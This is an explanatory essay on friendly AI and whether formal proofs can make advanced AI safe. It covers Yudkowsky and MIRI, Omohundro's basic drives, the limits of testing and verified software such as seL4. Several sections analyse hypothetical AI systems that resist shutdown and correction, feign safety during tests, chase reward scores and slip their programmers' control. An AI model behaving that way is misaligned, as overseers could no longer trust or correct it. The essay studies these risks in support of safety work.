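# Friendly AI and the case for formal guarantees of safety

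## What is a friendly AI?

A friendly AI is a highly capable artificial intelligence that reliably aims at what is good for people and keeps that aim as it rewrites itself. It is a design goal, and no such machine exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, coined the term and developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. He founded the institute in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of AI. He soon came to think that a machine more capable than people could do them enormous harm, and the institute began working on how to build one that would not. It took its present name in 2013 and was the main center of friendly AI research until it changed course.

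Most researchers now say "AI alignment" instead of "friendly AI". *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009, dates the switch to around 2015. An aligned AI reliably pursues aims that are good for people. The two terms mean nearly the same thing, although "friendly" always referred to machines at or above the human level, while researchers today also ask how well aligned much less capable systems are.

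### Politeness, obedience and Asimov's laws

As the LessWrong entry points out, a friendly AI need not be friendly in the everyday sense of being personable, compassionate or fun to spend time with. A machine that never talks to anyone could meet the definition, and a warm manner isn't enough for a chatbot to meet it.

A friendly AI is not the same as an obedient one. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design study of nearly book length, Yudkowsky (2001) insisted that a friendly AI is not a tool. Once mature, it would give its programmers' requests no more weight than anyone else's. He wanted it to resemble Martin Luther King rather than a toaster oven, which will set fire to bread as blindly as toast it. He also had a practical reason for distrusting orders. If someone told a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics, the machine might convert the solar system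 into computing hardware to do so. The person wanted the proof as a means to other things, and would not have killed six billion people to get it. Programmers who make the proof the machine's only final goal leave out everything that limited the request in that person's mind.

The programmers' own ideals were to have no special standing either. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and finally disappears. He added that he was not allowed to program any such picture into a friendly AI.

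Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, first listed in full in a 1942 story, require a robot, in order of priority, not to harm humans, to obey orders, and to protect itself. Yudkowsky thought them a literary device and a bad plan, writing that "the issue is creating a Friendly will, not controlling an unFriendly will". He argued that such laws assume a machine that wants to act against them. Its designers must then add a second inhibition to guard the first, and more to block any line of thought that might lead around them, until every gain in the machine's ability becomes a danger to its makers.

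### From good conduct to stable aims

In 2001, Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI by conduct, as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems able to make real-world plans. He deliberately left open what would go on inside those systems. He answered the complaint that morality is relative by arguing that if 95% of people agree that exterminating humanity would be bad, the designers have at least one definite target. Giving a machine the rest of what people value is much harder.

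The idea reached a wider audience through a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection Oxford University Press published in 2008. "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" opens by warning that people conclude too early that they understand AI. Yudkowsky argued that humanity has to choose, from a vast range of possible designs, one particular powerful system whose good effects it can legitimately assert, rather than try to predict what "AIs" in general will do. This put the burden of justification on whoever asserts those good effects, and the later demand for mathematical guarantees grew out of that burden.

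Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) gave a compact definition in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, calling for AI with "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". The definition now concerns an AI's motivation and no longer its conduct. They explained why with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Nobody could establish by inspecting Deep Blue that it would win, but an inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Similarly, they hoped for strong guarantees about what a machine is trying to do, but expected none about how things would turn out. This is a large concession, because a machine could satisfy the 2010 definition and still do terrible damage through ignorance.

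### The terms that the idea depends on

In this literature, an agent is any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve some goal, however it is built. Saying that an agent "wants" something is shorthand for how it ranks outcomes and chooses between them, and does not imply that it has feelings.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Since actions have uncertain results, the agent weights each number by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

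EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is its utility. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

The usual argument for describing advanced AI in this way appears in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, paying three fares without ending up any better off by their own standards. A theorem of economics states that an agent is open to losses of this kind unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro expected a machine that examines its own workings would find and remove such flaws. The theorem requires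 an agent's preferences to be consistent but does not restrict what they are.

Self-modification is a system changing its own software or hardware. The system's successors are the modified versions of itself and any new AIs it builds. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine good enough at self-modification would improve itself, use the improvement to find further ones, and leave human intelligence far behind. He called this process an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that progress could slow, since the easiest improvements come first and later ones may take more effort. They still thought a fast rise likely, partly because cheap hardware might let many copies run at high speed, and partly because humans are the first species able to build a technological civilisation and possibly the least intelligent one that could.

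In computer science, a specification is a precise statement of a property that a system must have, for instance that a program always returns a list in ascending order. A proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the system has that property in every case the proof's assumptions cover. Programmers can write both for a sorting routine, but nobody has written a specification of benevolence.

### Why friendliness is not the default

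Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that the complex features of human psychology are products of evolution and will not appear in source code on their own. He was mostly answering people who feared resentful, status-hungry robots. But the same argument implies that kindness will not appear on its own either, and that an agent will have whatever goals its makers happened to give it.

Most such goals have some consequences in common. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present in a sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". In his lecture, Omohundro gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so any action that leads to that outcome scores very low. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this step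 easily, although members of his audiences had angrily disputed it.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, observed that most goals require matter, energy and computation, and that more of these usually allows a better result. A utility function that counts only chess gives no weight to the harm done to a person whose resources the robot takes. Proponents therefore see the danger as indifference rather than malice. People need scarce resources to live, and Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that an AI may have other uses for those resources. It might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. They added that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent while it was weak, because being destroyed would end its work.

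Yudkowsky had described the same tendencies in 2001 as "convergent subgoals", with less alarm. An agent has no reason to survive after achieving a goal that can be completed once and for all, and no reason to survive at all if its goal is its own termination. If an agent's goals include people's welfare, a plan that destroys people ranks low by those goals, however many resources it yields. On this reading, which seems right, the drives are to be expected in machines whose goals leave people out, and they do not show that friendly AI is impossible.

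*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, raises a more radical objection. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves and positions over which its programmers defined it. The off switch is outside that space, and more computing power will not add it. This is correct about chess programs, but Omohundro was describing systems that pursue goals "by taking actions in the world", and such a system could have a model of the world that includes its own possible shutdown. His chess robot was an unfortunate example, because his conclusion holds for it only if its designers gave it such a model.

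### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky argues that a friendly AI would have reason to stay friendly even if it could rewrite its own aims. Many people conclude that no friendly AI would stay friendly for long, because a machine that can rewrite itself can presumably rewrite its aims. In 2001, Yudkowsky asked why Gandhi, who had free will, did not choose to be evil. He and his colleagues later gave the story its usual form, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he does not want to kill people and foresees that he would want to after taking it.

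Whether an agent accepts a change to its values depends on which values it uses to judge the change. In an example from Omohundro's lecture, a malicious arsonist proposes to make a book-loving agent love burning books. If the agent's utility is the number of books that survive, and it expects 1,000 to survive if it keeps its present goal and none if it accepts the new one, then its current utility function scores the two futures at 1,000 and 0, and it declines. The converted agent would rank them the other way round, but its preferences don't affect the decision because it does not exist yet.

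Designers therefore have to make an AI friendly from the start. Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that the task is to select, from all possible minds, an AI that prefers to be friendly, rather than to add a conscience module that constrains an AI against its preferences. Omohundro gave a reason to think that restraints would fail anyway: a machine forbidden to alter its own code may build a second program to run the altered version. But a machine whose aims are slightly wrong will also refuse correction, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

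The example also assumes that Gandhi knows what the pill does. Yudkowsky and colleagues made their claim only for an AI that "can correctly project the result of its own self-modifications", and they pictured such an AI making perhaps a million successive changes to its code, whereas Gandhi has to judge only one pill. Gandhi also knows what he values, but the first versions of a machine may have goals that are, as Omohundro noted, buried somewhere in an algorithm. Finally, Gandhi cares about people rather than a reading inside his own head. A chess robot whose utility is the number in its "games won" register can do best by raising that number without ever playing.

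Even a well-informed agent will sometimes take the pill. If a benefactor offered to save 2,000 books on condition that the book-loving agent became an arsonist, the arithmetic above would favour accepting. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote the 2010 paper, with a more realistic case in which an agent may deter its rivals by acquiring a taste for costly revenge and letting them see it. Agents keep their aims because doing so usually serves those aims, but a tendency with exceptions is a weak basis for a guarantee.

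It is also difficult to say what should stay the same. In 2001 Yudkowsky listed preserving current goals among the tendencies to avoid, because he wanted a machine that treats its goals as a best guess about friendliness and improves that guess. The 2010 paper raises the same concern with the example of an AI given the explicit values of 1800, which might now be fighting to bring back slavery. A stable AI must therefore be able to change its values, but only in ways that deserve to count as improvement, and this condition is much harder to define than Gandhi's refusal.

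### Would a rational machine be benevolent anyway?

Some philosophers think this effort is unnecessary. They hold that moral truths can be discovered by reasoning, as mathematical truths can, and that an agent that grasps one will be moved to act on it. On this view, a sufficiently rational machine would become good by reasoning. András Kornai, a mathematical linguist, made a similar case for AI in 2014, using an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being that action requires, and must claim a right to them simply as an agent. To be consistent, that agent must grant the same right to every other agent.

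Yudkowsky had once held a similar view. He wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that he had spent a year or two relying entirely on the possibility of an objective morality. He wanted, but did not have, a chain of reasoning that would make a mind with no preferences, one that "just sits and thinks", become friendly.

Yudkowsky later replied that an agent's skill at reaching goals does not determine which goals it has. He put a version of this reply to Bryan Caplan, an economist he was trying to win over to the larger argument about AI risk: "intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal", and "AIs are not automatically nice" (Caplan, 2016). Caplan accepted the second statement but found the rest too full of jargon to judge. The formula for expected utility makes the reply plausible, because better reasoning improves the estimates of the probabilities P but does not change the utilities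 U, which the calculation takes as given.

That does not refute Gewirth, who would answer that an agent with no regard for others has made a mistake the formula cannot detect. But his argument depends on the step from "I must claim this for myself" to "I must grant it to you". Many philosophers reject that step, and the chess robot can reject it too without losing any games as a result. In 2001, Yudkowsky would have welcomed an objective morality if one were available, but he thought the design should not depend on one.

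## Why do its proponents say that testing is not enough?

The proponents of friendly AI never proposed to do without tests, but they claim that no amount of testing could justify trusting a machine more capable than its testers. Their argument has four premises. Such a machine will meet situations that no test covered. It may solve problems in ways that its makers never imagined. If it is unsafe, it may behave well until it is strong enough not to. Some of its mistakes may be irreversible.

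*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which set out MIRI's research agenda, argues that tests and a gut feeling that the system will keep working are not enough, however extensive the tests, and that people also need a formal understanding of why it should. *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (Omohundro, 2015) goes further. It argues that nobody should deploy an advanced system without a very convincing argument for its safety, and that such an argument, if it is rigorously correct, is a mathematical proof. But an argument can be convincing without being a proof. Aviation authorities, for example, certify aircraft on arguments that mix calculation, tests and safety margins. The four premises support the need for something beyond testing more strongly than they support the need for proof.

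### Situations that no test covered

Testing samples a system's behavior. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three million such trials therefore support a rate below one in a million, but only if later uses resemble the trials. *Context disaster*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, illustrates this condition with two barrels. Draws from Barrel A can give a statistical guarantee about later draws from Barrel A. They may be informative about Barrel B if the barrels are similar, but they give no guarantee about it. Barrel A stands for an AI that is still weak and supervised, and Barrel B for the same AI after it has become more capable and been released.

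AI researchers have long told a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network built for the US Army to spot camouflaged tanks. Its makers trained it on half of their 200 photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The makers' test did not reveal this because the photographs they tested it on had the same pattern as the ones they trained it on.

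Generality makes the problem worse. MIRI pointed out in a 2014 article on safety engineering that people will want to use a general system in more and more environments, which makes it hard to construct valid tests in advance. The article quotes Hinchman and colleagues, who wrote in 2012 that it was becoming impossible to test every state and every range of inputs in flight-critical systems for the US Air Force. A system with only 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2³⁰⁰ possible input combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone with an artificial general. Existing techniques could establish that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general would run an entire war and could invent strategies that nobody had thought to write rules about.

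This premise is hard to dispute, but it also applies to people. A hospital hires a surgeon based on past operations, none of which was on its own patients. It can do this because it knows a lot about how surgeons work and what makes them fail. Similar knowledge about an AI would let people extend test results to new situations, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted that knowledge in a precise form.

### The oscillator that was a radio

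The agenda's evidence for solutions that nobody imagined comes from a real experiment. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best-scoring designs, determined how a board of programmable switches connected ten transistors. Each candidate was a physical circuit, and a computer measured its output. The target was 25,000 cycles per second, without the capacitors that normally set the timing.

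For any frequency above 60 cycles per second, a circuit's score was

*a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|),

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f*min and *f*max the lowest and highest of 20 frequencies sampled over two milliseconds, and *k* a constant. The long product rewards a steady signal near the target. The term *a* is there because transistors hardly ever start to oscillate by chance, so Layzell had to reward something else to get evolution going. A circuit could therefore earn points for any strong output, even noise.

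Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, with the circuit board's tracks acting as an aerial. These waves happened to be steady enough over two milliseconds to score. Soares and Fallenstein noted that a search on a simulated board would not have found this trick if the simulation had included only the features that seemed relevant.

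The experiment supports their premise, but it also offers some support for testing. The experimenters had chosen a score that rewarded noise, and a different test, with the oscilloscope, revealed the result. Proponents can reply that the circuit was not concealing anything and that its makers could examine it without time pressure.

The real oscillators, which the agenda does not mention, are the more worrying case. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Bird and Layzell found it difficult to establish exactly how the circuits worked. They simulated them with all the stray capacitance they expected the physical circuit to have, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate at all. The real circuits had passed the right test, but nobody knew which features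 of the laboratory they depended on.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

A capable AI, unlike a circuit, might know that someone is testing it. The MIRI article explains how deception could arise without human-like cunning. An AI needs a model of its surroundings to be useful, and its surroundings include its programmers, whose beliefs affect whether it keeps running. If it chooses actions by their expected results, it can choose some for their effect on those beliefs. When passing an inspection would serve its goals, it will have reason to look safer than it is.

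Probability theory shows how much this matters. After a system passes a test, the odds that it is unsafe are

odds(unsafe | pass) = odds(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe) / P(pass | safe).

If safe systems always pass a test and unsafe ones pass one time in a hundred, a pass cuts the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of 100. But if unsafe systems imitate safe ones perfectly, they always pass too, and even a thousand passes leave the odds unchanged. If the imitation is imperfect, any test that unsafe systems sometimes fail is still worth running.

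In 2014 this was a thought experiment. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Like the circuits that picked up radio waves, models trained this way sometimes score well without doing what their developers wanted.

If a model has learned to chase high scores, a high score is weak evidence of how it will behave when nobody is scoring it. Researchers have also found that recent models increasingly recognise safety tests as tests. Together, these findings make it more plausible than it was in 2014 that a machine could behave well in tests and differently afterwards. They do not establish the most alarming version of this premise, in which a machine patiently conceals aims of its own, because a model can chase scores without planning to wait for a chance to do harm.

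### A million changes to the code

Trial and error works only if people can try again after a failure, as car makers can after a crash test. People can correct a present-day AI by shutting it down and editing its code. Soares and Fallenstein warned that a more capable system might acquire new hardware, alter its own software or create other agents, which would leave its programmers with "only dubious control".

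A machine that rewrites itself would have many opportunities for a mistake of this kind. Yudkowsky and colleagues required every one of perhaps a million successive changes to be free of catastrophic effects. If each change has an independent probability *p* of disaster, the chance that *n* changes produce none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

With *p* at one in a million and *n* at a million, this probability is e⁻¹, or about 37%. To raise it to 99%, the risk of each change must be no more than about one in 100 million. By the rule given above, testers would need about 300 million clean trials to establish that the risk of a single change is that low.

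Yudkowsky contrasted this with the way engineers verify computer chips. A chip may have 155 million transistors, and its makers cannot patch it once they have sold it. They also cannot test every input, since a circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Omohundro mentioned that Intel wrote off $475 million because of an undetected fault in the way its Pentium processor divided numbers, and then began to verify its hardware with formal methods.

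Yudkowsky described a procedure in which a human engineer chooses the intermediate steps of a proof, a theorem-proving program fills in the details, and a simple verifier checks every line. He wrote that a proof of ten billion steps is then "just as reliable as a proof of ten steps". People would miss errors in a text of that length, and theorem provers at the time could not find such a proof unaided because the number of possible steps to search grows exponentially. He suggested that an AI might combine human inventiveness with a machine's reliability when it changed its own code, and so keep its goals stable through a great many changes.

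With proof, the remaining doubts do not accumulate from one change to the next, because they concern things that all the steps share, such as the axioms, the verifier and the hardware. If there is a 1% chance that something in this shared foundation is wrong, then even after a million proved changes there is still a 99% chance that the proved property holds. A proof gives no assurance about anything that its specification leaves out.

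The 37% figure assumes that failures are independent, and there is a good reason to doubt that. The same program would approve every change, so its mistakes would tend to have a common cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the program has a flaw, and that the flaw ruins one change in 10,000. The average risk per change is still one in a million. But there is a 99% chance that the program has no flaw and no change ever fails, so the chance of surviving all million changes is about 99% instead of 37%.

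The risk also need not stay the same with each change. If the first change carries a risk of 1%, the next 0.1%, the next 0.01% and so on, the total stays below 2% however many changes follow. A machine that got better at checking its work as it improved might achieve this. However, people would need a reason to expect the risk to fall so fast, and test results from the early versions could not provide one on their own.

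The calculation also assumes that nobody can repair a bad change before the next one. If an outside check catches and reverses 99% of the bad changes, a risk of one in a million becomes one in 100 million, and the chance of survival rises from 37% to 99%. Whether such checks are possible depends on where the error is. The MIRI article allowed for occasional mistakes in a machine's speech or object recognition, but called for strong assurance about the part that approves changes. A flaw in that part may lead the machine to approve that same flaw. A machine whose aims have changed also has no more reason to change them back than Gandhi would have after taking the pill.

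The 37% figure is therefore an illustration, not an estimate. It shows that a small risk at each step does not guarantee safety over a long series, and that the outcome depends on how errors are related and whether anyone outside has time to correct them.

### What "formal understanding" means

Soares and Fallenstein used "formal understanding" to mean a precise account of the problem a system is supposed to solve and of why that particular system can be expected to solve it. They were not asking for software verification, which they left out of their agenda because an active community was already working on it. They conceded that nobody could explain why a practical system works before there was one to examine, but they thought the problem itself could be studied straight away.

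Proponents explained the idea with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton that was then touring the United States. Poe compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argued that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess the position does not determine either player's next move. He concluded that no machine could play chess, so a person must be controlling the Turk. There was a man hidden inside, but people later built machines that could play chess.

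Poe lacked an idea that the mathematician Claude Shannon set out in 1950. The possible continuations of a game form a tree, with the present position at the root and a branch for each legal move. Each path through the tree ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and one can work backwards from those endings to evaluate earlier positions. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Repeating this step back to the root identifies the best move. No computer can build the full tree, but the idea defines what a chess program should approximate. A programmer who uses a shortcut, such as counting the pieces on each side, can then say what the shortcut stands in for and when it is likely to mislead. Soares and Fallenstein wanted similar foundations for general intelligence.

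The chess analogy is good evidence that theory helps people design a machine, but weaker evidence that they need theory to trust one, because people judge chess programs mostly by having them play. That works in chess because a test game is just like a real one and a lost game does no harm. Proponents say neither condition will hold for advanced AI. The agenda also admits that applications have often come before theory, but argues that this order is too dangerous when mistakes can kill people.

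Yudkowsky answered the objection that nobody can predict a machine cleverer than its makers by arguing that engineers need only understand the design they choose. He began with a 1953 theorem that no general method can tell what an arbitrary program will compute, even whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers can still build chips that multiply, because they pick designs they understand. Likewise, a civil engineer need not predict the strength of every possible structure, only design one bridge that will certainly bear 30 tons, with a margin for safety. Yudkowsky feared that people would instead build AI by accumulating tricks that worked but that nobody deeply understood. Today's leading models fit that description fairly well. Their developers choose a general design and a training method, and the training then sets billions of numbers. The developers only partly understand how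 those numbers work together.

### Will there be time to find the mistakes?

Some critics thought the discussion premature. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield compared worry about an intelligence explosion to worry about faster-than-light travel. If people imagined that someone might invent such travel within a century, and heard enough nightmare scenarios about its misuse, they would want to stop all research on it. Winfield thought that worrying about an intelligence explosion was a similar mistake and drew attention away from climate change and bioterrorism.

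The comparison was doubtful even then, because known physics appears to rule out faster-than-light travel, whereas human brains prove that matter can be generally intelligent. The comparison is much weaker now that AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. This is the sort of feedback from which Good expected an intelligence explosion to start, though it is not one yet. Winfield's concern about priorities does not depend on the comparison, since a risk may be real and still get more attention than it deserves.

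Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI, accepted that the technology carried significant risks but rejected what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". As worded on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the idea is that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AI is "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race". In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) reconstructed the argument that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design will probably improve itself very fast, and will probably become one of the many kinds of superhuman mind that have no place for fragile human values. He found the argument sensible given its premises, but he did not accept them.

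As he states it, the argument does not support "highly likely", because two steps that are each 70% likely give a conclusion that is only 49% likely. The comparison with a draw from all possible minds is also questionable, because designers build on human data and discard versions that behave badly, rather than picking minds at random. Proponents can answer that discarding bad behaviour selects for machines that look good in tests, which is the problem of imitation again. They can also point out that a chance of human extinction far below 49% would justify a great deal of work on safety, though it would not show that the work has to consist of proofs.

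The dispute that bears most directly on testing is about how quickly AI will advance. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky debated it online in late 2008. Hanson argued that the great accelerations in past growth, with farming and then with industry, came from many innovations by many people who copied and traded with one another. He expected advances in AI to be spread out in the same way, with no single project suddenly outgrowing the rest of the world. If he is right, people will see many failures in weaker systems before they have to rely on stronger ones, and rival systems will limit the damage that any one system can do.

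Yudkowsky thought a single machine might pull far ahead by improving itself. Proponents compare self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.999 further ones of the same size, a single improvement produces about 1,000 in all and the process dies out. If the average is 1.001, the process can grow without limit. So steady progress up to now would not rule out a sudden rise later. But this arithmetic is no reason to expect the average to pass 1, or to stay above 1 as the easy improvements run out.

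In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down explicit curves for the return on investment in intelligence, meaning how much additional capability a given amount of capability can produce, and say which curves it thinks history has already ruled out. The proposal was fair, and it shows that neither side had much to base calculations on at the time.

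So far, events look more like Hanson's account. Several companies have advanced more or less together, through a series of models that they could test before release, and competitors have followed within months. AI's growing role in AI research could still change the pace. Gradual progress weakens the premise that mistakes cannot be undone, and it makes each new system more like the last one that people tested. It does much less to address the concern that a model may behave well as a strategy, because a model that can recognise a test can do so however slowly its successors arrive.

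## What can a proof establish about an AI system?

A proof can establish that a program has a precisely stated property, given assumptions about the computer that runs it. Proponents of friendly AI wanted such a proof about an AI's aims, but did not expect one about the results of its actions.

### Aims and outcomes

Deep Blue, the chess computer in the 2010 paper, illustrates the difference. Someone with its source code could in principle prove that it always plays the move its search scores highest. That would show that the program is trying to win. Whether it wins also depends on how good the scores are and how well Kasparov plays. Deep Blue was trying to win both of its matches against him, but it lost in 1996 and won in 1997.

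Yudkowsky and colleagues thought guarantees about an AI's aims might be feasible because a computer chip, unlike the world outside it, is an almost perfectly deterministic environment. They also thought such guarantees would be enough for many purposes, because an agent whose aims are intact can correct its picture of the world and try again if a tactic fails.

For an agent designed to maximise expected utility, such a guarantee would be a proof that its code chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The proof would not show that the agent's probabilities are accurate, or that its utility function expresses what people want. It would also require that someone can find the utility function in the code. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its scoring rules, but nobody can yet identify the part of a large trained model that contains its aims.

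In *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, argued that no system could be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because people can never be certain that a formal specification captures everything they care about or that their proof contains no mistake. He expected the specification to be harder to write for friendliness than for computer security, because it involves a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably friendly", although Yudkowsky had used similar wording in 2008.

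Muehlhauser's summary was "If we prove it correct, it might work", and he added that without a proof it definitely would not. He gave good evidence for the modest first claim but no argument for the second, which is far stronger. He said in a footnote that verifying only a top layer that controls the rest of the AI might be enough.

### Codes that were "provably secure"

Muehlhauser's evidence came from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption system together with a proof about its security. In its simplest form, the user chooses two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product *n*. Anyone can then encrypt a message, written as a number *m*, by computing

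*c* = *m*² mod *n*,

which is the remainder after dividing *m*² by *n*. To decrypt it, the user finds a square root of *c* in this arithmetic of remainders. That is easy for someone who knows the two primes.

Rabin proved that breaking the code is at least as hard as factoring *n*, because anyone who can find these square roots can also recover the primes. Suppose *n* is 77 and an attacker picks the number 10, squares it to get 100, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 23. In this arithmetic 23 has four square roots: 10, 32, 45 and 67. Someone who computes a root cannot tell which number the attacker started from, so half the time the answer will be 32 or 45. If it is 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77.

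The proof is correct, but cryptographers assume that factoring large numbers is hard, which nobody has proved. Ron Rivest also pointed out an attack that Rabin's security requirements had left out. If an attacker can trick the user into decrypting a number of the attacker's choice, the user supplies the square root, and the attacker can factor *n* by the steps above, the same ones used to argue that the system is secure against an eavesdropper.

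Other attackers have used information that the designers did not consider part of the system. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to attack an early version of RSA, another encryption system, by studying the error messages it returned after failed attempts. Attackers can sometimes recover secrets by measuring the power a computer uses or the radiation it gives off, and most security proofs do not cover such attacks.

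Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues proposed a new type of digital signature, with a four-page proof of its security. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain an error. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, collects many such mistakes and finds that most flawed proofs are of true claims. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. This is less reassuring in security, where attackers look for the false theorems.

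A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, so it can catch nearly all errors of reasoning, but it cannot detect a false assumption or a way of attacking the system that its users overlooked.

### A kernel with a proof

The best-known example of machine-checked proof in working software is seL4, a microkernel, which is a very small version of the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and other programs' access to it. It has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with several million in Linux. In 2009 a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein completed a proof of its "functional correctness", which means that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows.

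*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes three security properties that the team then proved using this result. No component running on the kernel can gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it. No component can change data without the policy's permission, a property called integrity. In a suitably configured system, no component can learn about another without permission. Klein told MIRI in a 2014 interview that proving integrity took a twentieth of the effort of the original proof, because the team could reason about the specification and ignore the code.

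Gernot Heiser, another of the kernel's developers, explains that these proofs assume, among other things, that a small amount of low-level code and the code that starts the machine are correct, and that the hardware is understood correctly. The proof about learning without permission also leaves out timing, so one component might still infer something from how long another takes.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. In 2013 professional attackers hired by the agency broke into the original software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. They gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then did most of the work of rebuilding the software on seL4.

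The programme's design confined untrusted software, such as the camera's, to a sealed-off copy of Linux. Only one small component could pass messages from there or from the radio to the flight computer, and it forwarded only commands with valid authentication from the ground station. In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

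Most of the helicopter's software had no proof, and nobody proved the whole system secure. The designers assumed that the cryptography was sound, and they did not try to defend against radio jamming. They also introduced the new layout and the verified kernel together, so it is unclear from the flight how much each contributed. Still, the flight shows that a proof about a small part can help protect a much larger system.

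The same theorems would apply if the sealed-off compartment held a powerful AI instead of camera software. They would establish which parts of the computer the AI cannot alter, but not what the AI is trying to do or whether a message it is allowed to send will mislead its reader. This guarantee differs from the one MIRI wanted because it limits a program's powers whatever its aims. *Beliefs about Formal Methods and AI Safety*, a LessWrong post by an advocate of such methods, therefore treats proof as one layer of defence among several.

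### Rice's theorem

Some critics argue that no guarantee about an advanced AI is possible even in principle. They mainly cite Rice's theorem, the 1953 result that Yudkowsky had in mind when he compared AI to bridge building. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states the theorem this way. If a set *P* contains some, but not all, of the functions that programs can compute, then no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether the function that program computes belongs to *P*.

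For example, *P* might contain every function that never produces a dangerous instruction. The theorem covers only what programs compute. Properties of the code itself can still be easy to check, such as whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can always do this. If a checker could, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

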